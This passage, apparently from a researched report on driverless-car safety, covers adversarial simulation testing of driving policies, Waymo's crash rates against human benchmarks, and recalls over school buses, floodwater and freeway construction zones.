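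Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 nine-second scenes among replayed human traffic. Plain self-play caused collisions in 2.1% of the scenes, and self-play with 30 minutes of human data caused them in 0.7%. A leading imitation method caused collisions in 1.6%, despite learning from 52 days of driving. With three hours of human data, self-play's collisions were also milder. Only 2% of them changed a car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for plain self-play. The self-play policies with human data kept larger gaps and no longer rushed to their destinations.

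But the 30-minute policy also left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%, so the share of drives it completed without colliding or leaving the road barely changed, at 96.8% compared with 96.7%. The human data made the policy safer for other road users but didn't make it fail less often overall, though three hours or more of data did reduce overall failures slightly. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the policies with human data still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

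### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Researchers have also trained simulated traffic to attack driving policies. An adversary that may do anything can simply ram the car, which reveals nothing about the policy, so they usually keep the attacks plausible. The method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) aims to choose the other car's path with a probability proportional to

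P₀ · e^(−J/τ)

P₀ is how likely the path is in ordinary traffic, J is the reward the policy would collect against it, and τ is a constant. If τ is 1, lowering the policy's reward by three points multiplies a path's weight by about 20, so a dangerous cut-in can come up as often as a harmless manoeuvre that is 20 times more common. The adversary keeps learning as the policy improves. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) instead turn a model of normal traffic into an attacker that picks one car in each scene and adds a second only if that is likely to make the attack more severe.

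Training on such attacks can help a great deal. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), it cut one planner's collision rate in staged dangerous scenes from 28.0% to 12.2%, and another's from 37.5% to 19.2%. The attacks worked best when they targeted the planner being trained. Adversarial scenes not tailored to a planner reduced the first one's rate only to 19.1% and left the second one's slightly higher, at 38.8%. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) also warns that too strong an adversary can deprive a policy of useful feedback, so that the policy becomes overcautious and doesn't learn to avoid accidents.

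A high collision rate in adversarial traffic doesn't always mean the driving policy is flawed. In *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025), adversarial traffic raised the at-fault collision rate from 8.00% to 17.25% for a car that held its speed, and from 0.02% to 19.50% for a car that replayed a human driver's recorded path. The human had driven well in the original traffic, but the replayed car couldn't brake in response to the changed traffic.

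None of these experiments attacked a policy trained purely by self-play, so their collision rates can't be applied to Gigaflow. The closest equivalent of the KataGo experiment would be to freeze Gigaflow's policy and train one other driver to make it crash, counting only crashes that a careful human in the policy's place could have avoided.

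## Crash rates of driverless cars on public roads

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. According to the company, they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. These miles include the sensor errors, odd drivers and unmodelled situations that self-play simulators leave out. The crash data are strong evidence about injuries but not yet about deaths. Waymo's competitors publish too little data to calculate a comparable rate.

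### What is learned in a Waymo

Trained networks determine most of what a Waymo does on the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of nearby objects, plus numerical codes for details that the list omits. A slower network, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets camera images of unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, this network can prompt the car to turn round even if the lane is physically clear. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car.

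Perception, prediction and planning therefore all depend on training. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the common contrast between Waymo's hand-written rules and Tesla's neural networks greatly exaggerates the difference.

Waymo's training differs greatly from KataGo's. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of people driving, but its driverless cars now supply far more miles. A learned program called the Critic searches those miles for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives for the networks to learn from. Waymo also trains the networks by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Waymo's crash record is therefore evidence about learned driving in general rather than pure self-play.

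Detailed maps give the networks the road layout in advance, which helps when visibility is poor. A separate validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo calls this runtime monitor "AI-based" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), so it isn't just a short hand-written program that engineers could verify line by line. The network that proposes the path also supplies signals for checking it, so the network and the validation layer may not fail independently.

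The cars can also request advice from remote human assistants, and can reject it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The fleet drove four million miles a week, so it got at most about 11 seconds of human attention per mile. That is too little for people to have been driving the cars remotely, but a few seconds of advice can still matter in a difficult situation. The advice can also be wrong. In Austin, an assistant told a car that a school bus had no active signals, and the car illegally passed it.

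Waymo told Congress that it had never used remote driving, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, but they had done so only in training. It is unknown how often the cars ask for help, because Waymo and six other companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

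### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo takes its crashes from the reports it has to file with NHTSA and counts them regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |

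The 55 avoided crashes in the first row imply about 3 crashes for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. The human figure is based on police-reported crashes and estimated miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates, and it counts each crashed vehicle separately. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's rate also counts crashed vehicles, so comparing it with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it should.

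The next adjustment is for location, because dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have five injury crashes per million miles in the centre and one in the suburbs. If robotaxis do 80% of their driving in the centre, the human benchmark is 4.2. If people do only 25% of their driving there, the citywide average is 2. Comparing robotaxis with that average would be unfair because they drive more in the areas where crashes are more common.

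Waymo also corrects for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. The true number is therefore the number in police records divided by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The company doesn't correct the other two rows, although people probably fail to report some of those crashes too.

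The benchmark excludes freeways, which generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to compare separately. Leaving freeways out is fair if Waymo's miles are also on surface streets, but any freeway miles in its total would make its cars look somewhat safer than they are.

The comparison is still imperfect because Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, and the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers as well as old cars. The cars' age probably explains little. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021.

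Chance has little effect on the injury figure, which is based on about 180 Waymo crashes, but it matters more for the serious crashes, of which there were three. If crashes happen independently, that count is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the 58 expected crashes, this is a reduction of 85% to 99%. The range doesn't account for possible errors in the benchmark. However, the injury reduction is at least 65% in each of the five areas, and Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes on the previous update, thinks the consistency across locations supports the conclusions.

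All the figures combine miles from every software version that Waymo has used without a driver, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a comparison. The current version drove only some of those miles.

### Which crashes remain

The reduction is largest in crashes that a driver can do most to prevent. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

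Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, often while it was waiting at a light or stop sign. In another 24, someone hit the Waymo from a different direction. Only four of the remaining six involved a collision with the Waymo, and fault in those was mixed or unclear.

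These results are evidence against one step in the argument from games, the inference that hidden flaws will cause frequent harm. Waymo's networks may contain flaws as bad as KataGo's, but those flaws rarely cause serious crashes in ordinary traffic. Either traffic seldom triggers them, or the validation layer, remote assistants and other drivers usually prevent a serious crash when it does.

Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes that its cars contribute to without being hit. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane. An SUV going around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, so the comparison doesn't count the crash. Police records also leave out human drivers who contribute to crashes this way, but if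 driverless cars stop in dangerous places more often than people do, the omission favours them.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, handled unreported crashes differently. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with the crash reports that driverless car companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and crashes with a human in control. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos.

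| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

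The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, though only 14 Waymo crashes had a known injury. Seven more had an unknown outcome, and if all seven had injured someone, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 72%.

The Austin result is very weak evidence, because human drivers would have averaged only 1.9 crashes over the same distance. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its own benchmark.

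The weak result in San Francisco is harder to dismiss, but it may come mostly from geography. Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city, whereas Teoh and colleagues' human figures also cover Oakland and surrounding areas. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's location-weighted benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, or about 4.6 before its correction for unreported crashes. The large reduction that Waymo reports in San Francisco therefore depends heavily on its location adjustment. Even compared with human drivers across the wider region, Waymo's injury crash rate in Teoh and colleagues' data was about 76% lower, based on five crashes.

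Waymo's injury figures are also lower because some of its cars carry nobody who could be hurt. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, and 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with an occupied one. Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so the airbag comparison is a useful check, and it also shows an 82% reduction.

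The two analyses aren't fully independent, since both use Waymo's crash reports and mileage. But both find large reductions despite handling unreported crashes and location differently, so those choices are unlikely to explain the whole result. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a car safe.

Some critics cite citywide totals instead. Streetsblog NYC (2026) notes that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, and that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. But in 2024 Waymo drove only about 0.1% of the non-freeway miles in each of these urban areas, so even a perfect safety record could hardly have changed these totals.

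### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo's driverless cars have been involved in at least three fatal crashes:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit an empty Waymo that had legally stopped, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing for a right turn and yielding to a pedestrian. The rider fell into the road, and another vehicle struck the rider and drove away, as Boing Boing (2025) reported. A copy of the federal crash report, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the same account of the first collision.
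- In Dallas in August 2026, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

On these accounts, the Waymo started none of the crashes. Only the first two happened during the 271.3 million miles. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate of 1.10 partly because it counts every driver involved, and a crash that kills one person may involve several drivers. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in fatal crashes about six times over Waymo's distance.

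A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to have six fatal crashes, but it would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The record of two therefore suggests a lower rate than that of human drivers, but the evidence falls just short of the usual 95% standard, and it is weaker if the list of crashes is incomplete. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

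A comparison that leaves out the two crashes because Waymo didn't cause them should also leave out the many human drivers who didn't cause the fatal crashes they were in. That would lower the human rate. Without the two crashes, Waymo would have a clean record almost as long as the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths, but it would need more miles than that to beat the lower human rate.

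Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its own system replacing one of the human drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the system avoids some deadly human mistakes. The test provides much less evidence about mistakes that only a learned controller would make, because it includes only crashes that humans had.

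### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. She had got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed in front of it into the Waymo's path, according to preliminary federal findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Waymo said in a statement quoted by School Transportation News that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph.

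Waymo compares its cars with a model human driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". The model represents someone sober and alert who is already looking at the danger, a much higher standard than average driving. Engineers reconstruct an event in simulation and calculate what the model driver would have done. Fortune (2023) reported that after a Waymo killed a dog in San Francisco, the company used this method to conclude that the crash had been unavoidable.

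The Santa Monica comparison mainly measures how soon the driver starts braking. If the Waymo and the human both brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the Waymo only has to start about a quarter of a second earlier to hit the girl at 6 mph instead of 14 mph. The difference matters because an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

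But the comparison starts both drivers at the Waymo's speed, and a careful person might have been driving more slowly before the girl appeared. If the model driver takes one second to react, approaching at 15 mph instead of 17 mph cuts the impact speed from 14 mph to about 8 mph. At 12 mph, the car stops before reaching her. The Waymo was within the 25 mph limit, but Understanding AI notes that it was school drop-off time and that a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away.

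NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school area, according to BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child*. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own investigation into the cause. Waymo's figure of 14 mph, even if correct, doesn't show whether the car approached too fast. Crash rates avoid this limitation because they include crashes that a driver could have prevented by slowing down in advance.

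### Tesla, Zoox and other operators

American driverless-car companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not how many miles their cars drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so the other companies' crash rates can't be calculated. The table uses Understanding AI's figures.

| Operator | Public crash record | Why it doesn't give a crash rate |
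| --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla robotaxis | 2 injury crashes in July 2025, none from August to mid-March 2026 | No matching mileage, and crash descriptions redacted |
| Zoox | 5 injury crashes from August 2025 to mid-March 2026 | No matching mileage, and some cars had test drivers |
| May Mobility | 2 injury crashes in the same period | No matching mileage, and at least one vehicle had a safety driver |
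| Apollo Go, China | No official public crash data | More than 118 million driverless miles, but no crash count |

The robotaxi company Avride can't be given a rate either without its driverless mileage.

Tesla's months without an injury crash are hard to evaluate because the mileage is missing. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin, where Tesla's robotaxis operate, is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. Tesla would need about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. If its cars drove only 100,000 miles, human drivers at the benchmark rate would have about a 72% chance of covering the same distance without an injury crash. Tesla's remote staff can also drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, so the record may not reflect the software alone.

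Tesla also sells a supervised system, Full Self-Driving, to ordinary drivers, who have to watch the road and take over when necessary. Its crash rate would measure the software and the driver together, because it depends on both how often the software makes mistakes and how often the driver catches them. To judge the software alone, researchers would also need to know how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't. IIHS warns that supervising a car is monotonous and can make drivers less attentive. In one of May Mobility's crashes, in Atlanta in January 2026, the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which prevented the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant.

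In one of Zoox's five injury crashes, another car rear-ended a Zoox that was braking. In another, a scooter rider crossed against the light and hit the corner of a Zoox. In a third, a Zoox collided with an SUV while changing lanes, and it is unclear from the report whether the Zoox had cut the SUV off. These accounts come from the company, and without knowing how many miles its cars drove, we can't tell whether five crashes is a lot.

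Waymo's results don't show how safe its competitors' cars are. Cruise, its main American rival until 2023, had 38 driverless crashes that year that Teoh and colleagues judged possibly serious enough to report to the police, while Waymo had 16. Cruise may have driven more miles, so the counts don't prove that its cars were less safe. It stopped driverless operations that October, after another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

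Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, has announced enough driverless miles for a useful comparison, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove people's posts about crashes and other problems with driverless cars. In April 2026, a failure large enough to be noticed abroad stopped Apollo Go's cars across the city of Wuhan, including on freeways, and several crashes appear to have followed.

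## Characteristic mistakes of driverless fleets

Waymo's cars rarely injure anyone, but they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into freeway lanes closed for construction. Almost none of these events ended in a collision, so they hardly affect the company's crash rates. Waymo responded to each kind of mistake with a software fix or a restriction on where its cars drive, but several of the mistakes happened again. A company that recalls vehicles in the United States has to tell NHTSA what went wrong, and these filings help distinguish a failed fix from a different fault that causes the same mistake.

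| Case | Main cause | Known events | Harm | After the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chains and gates, 2022–24 | Perception of thin objects | At least 7 low-speed crashes | No injuries | No reported return |
| Cruise crash, 2023 | Wrong classification of an impact | 1 | A woman dragged about 20 feet | Driverless service never resumed |
| School buses, 2025–26 | Prediction and planning, and in one case remote staff | At least 32 by January 2026 | No collisions in the recall filing | More violations, but no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo |
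| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Stopping to wait for remote staff | Unknown | Blocked streets | Cars blocked streets again in 2026, at floodwater |
| Floodwater, 2026 | Planning: the car slowed but didn't stop | 1 in the recall filing, more a month later | An empty car swept into a creek | Cars drove into floodwater again |
| Closed freeways, 2026 | Perception and planning | 13 in April and May, 3 in November | No reported collisions | Came back within five months |

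### School buses

Texas and other states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Atlanta's schools recorded six Waymos driving past stopped buses between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident there on 22 September. The car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm.

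NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. By late November, Austin's school district had documented 19 such incidents. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes a letter from the district about one in which a Waymo passed the bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

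Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the behaviour to an interaction between a software release dated 20 August and a feature that makes the cars move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that had detected a school bus and correctly waited for it sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. This is an example of the risk in software changes that Littlewood and Strigini described.

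Waymo's engineers found the school bus problem in October while looking into a rise in violations. Waymo released the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall was mostly paperwork, since the cars already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company said it believed its cars were now better than human drivers in this situation.

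The faulty release can't explain every violation. The first one in Atlanta happened in May, three months before the release, and the engineers were investigating an increase in violations, which implies that some cars were already passing buses. Fixing the August fault would have left any older cause in place.

Violations continued. Austin's school district told NHTSA of five in November after Waymo had announced its update, though some of those cars may not have received it yet. By late January 2026, the count had reached 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

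One of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. There was no collision.

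Five human drivers broke the same law at the same bus within a short time, four of them before the Waymo moved, so people evidently make this mistake too. The Waymo's mistake was odd because the car relied on an assistant in another state to tell whether the bus's lights were flashing. A human driver who had stopped and was looking at the bus wouldn't need that help. The assistant's error also made the fallback worse than having none, because the car would have obeyed the law if it had waited until the bus left.

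The NTSB was soon investigating another violation in Austin, on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). On 6 November 2026 (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, 2026), NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check on whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency said it did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (quoted in Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

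The fix could have reduced the rate of violations even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the corrected software and its successors were in use for almost a year, during which the fleet's weekly mileage roughly doubled. If there were 20 violations in 18 million miles before the fix and 30 in 105 million miles of driving during school terms after it, 60% of the violations would have come after the fix, but the rate per mile would have fallen by about three quarters. Austin's own count also suggests a decline, with 19 violations from the start of the school year to late November and only four more by late January, although that period included the Christmas holidays.

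So the fix probably helped, but it didn't stop the violations. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, and a count of those encounters before and after the update would show how much the fix helped.

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks how a company should decide when to stand down if its software demonstrably breaks road rules, and points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. The case for standing down was fairly strong, because the danger was confined to a few predictable hours a day and the company didn't yet know whether its fix had worked.

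### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on higher-speed roads they might slow down for such water but not stop.

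Like the school bus failures, this one was in planning rather than perception. It also seems to have gone unnoticed for a long time. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, and the fleet had driven more than 200 million miles by the time of the accident, the only event mentioned in the filing.

Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could drive, without changing the driving software. From the day of the accident, it used weather controls and altered maps to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix when it filed the recall.

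This kind of restriction only works if the company can predict where the water will be. On 20 May a Waymo in Atlanta drove a journalist through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded, and another stalled in water that almost reached its headlights, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. It isn't clear whether the Atlanta streets were fast enough for the recall to cover them. If they were, the restriction failed; otherwise, the recall described the defect too narrowly.

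An average encounter rate can also be misleading for floods, because they aren't spread evenly over the miles driven. A fleet that meets a flood once in 200 million miles on average may go months without meeting one, and then many of its cars may meet one on the same afternoon during a single storm.

By November, Waymo's cars in San Francisco were making nearly the opposite mistake. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that cars stopped at flooded streets and stayed there, one of them in the middle of a crosswalk, and that Waymo paused its service in the city. Stopping is safer for a passenger than driving into a creek. But a car that can't judge how deep the water is will make one mistake or the other wherever its designers set the threshold for stopping.

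### Closed freeways

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in late 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calls freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Roadworks turned out to be one of the difficulties.

The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists two groups of events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone or may have prioritized avoiding another hazard.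 For example, a planner that gives more weight to avoiding a nearby truck than a row of cones can treat an empty closed lane as the safest place on the road.

Nobody was hurt, but the cars were driving fast in places where people work. A passenger told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that his car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

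Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days, a mild example of the danger of shared flaws. Seven human drivers in one region would be unlikely to make this mistake independently on the same day, but seven copies of the same software can easily do so in similar conditions.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It was still developing the remedy when it notified NHTSA, according to the agency's letter of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). By the end of the month, the whole fleet had new software that recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The cars started returning to freeways on 25 June.

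On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service everywhere.

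Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One again concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. That resembles the school-bus fault, in which the car also stopped correctly and then drove on too soon, though the immediate causes differed.

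### Fallbacks that caused trouble

A driverless car's usual fallback is to stop, which works well when one car in a large fleet needs to. But the December 2025 power failure in San Francisco, which Cummings described, affected many cars at once, and they stopped in the middle of city streets.

Driverless cars can block a city when too many of them wait for remote help at once. If an answer takes 30 seconds, Waymo's roughly 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute, which is plenty for 3,000 cars that seldom need help. But if a blackout led 500 cars to ask once every two minutes, they would make 250 requests a minute, and the queue would grow by 110 every minute. Each waiting car is also an obstacle that may cause others to ask for help. Waymo presumably chose the number of assistants for problems that occur independently.

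A fleet can block a city, possibly with ambulances caught in the traffic, even if no car misjudges anything, because waiting for advice may be a sensible choice for each car separately. Baidu has had this problem as well as Waymo. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that the April failure in Wuhan stopped at least a hundred of Baidu's taxis in traffic. Waymos caused the same kind of obstruction in San Francisco that November, when they were stopped by a new trigger, floodwater.

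The worst outcome of a fallback so far happened because the car moved instead of stopping. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise car braked hard but still ran over a woman whom a human driver had knocked into its path. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, according to Cruise's recall filing the following month. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it drove towards the kerb with the woman underneath it.

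Pulling over is the right thing to do after a scrape with another car, but a person who had just seen a pedestrian disappear under the bonnet would almost certainly have stayed put. The Cruise car stopped after the first impact. If it had stayed there instead of pulling over, the investigation would have focused mainly on the human driver who hit the woman first.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash. By then California had suspended its permits, partly because regulators believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise has since lost its permits for driverless testing and driverless passenger service, according to a California State Assembly analysis. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024. The updated cars never returned to driverless service, so nobody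 knows how well the change would have worked.

### How well the fixes held

At least one of Waymo's repairs seems to have lasted. In 2024 NHTSA was investigating 31 incidents, including several crashes into "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid" (Carrier Management, 2024). Waymo's software sometimes failed to detect thin obstacles such as gates and chains, which had led to at least seven low-speed crashes since 2022. The company updated every car by the end of 2024 and filed the recall, for 1,212 vehicles, in May 2025, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. NHTSA closed its investigation after the updates, and none of the later recalls described here involves chains or gates.

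That may be because mistakes about chains are easier to fix. A chain is an obstacle whatever its purpose, so a car that learns to detect chains can treat them all alike. With a school bus or a row of cones, the car has to work out who is allowed to go where and for how long, which can depend on a flashing light or a gesture. It can get this wrong in many ways, and correcting one mistake doesn't correct the others.

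Waymo's other co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the September school-bus incident an "edge case". That understates the problem, because school buses are on the road every school day. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that in June 2026 CNN found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic or had difficulty with obstacles that people handle instinctively. Waymo called them largely isolated, which could be true even of hundreds of incidents, since the fleet drives four million miles a week. Without a similar search for human mistakes, the total can't show whether the cars do worse than people.

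The freeway case most resembles KataGo's. Wu's retraining stopped the original adversary, but new adversaries then won with different rings. Waymo's improved closure information was meant to handle ramps like those in Phoenix, but a month later cars drove between cones in the Bay Area. The June software was meant to handle that too, but in November cars entered another closure. Whether the June fix failed or a new flaw appeared depends on whether all closures count as one kind of situation. The same problem arises in deciding how many kinds of ring there are.

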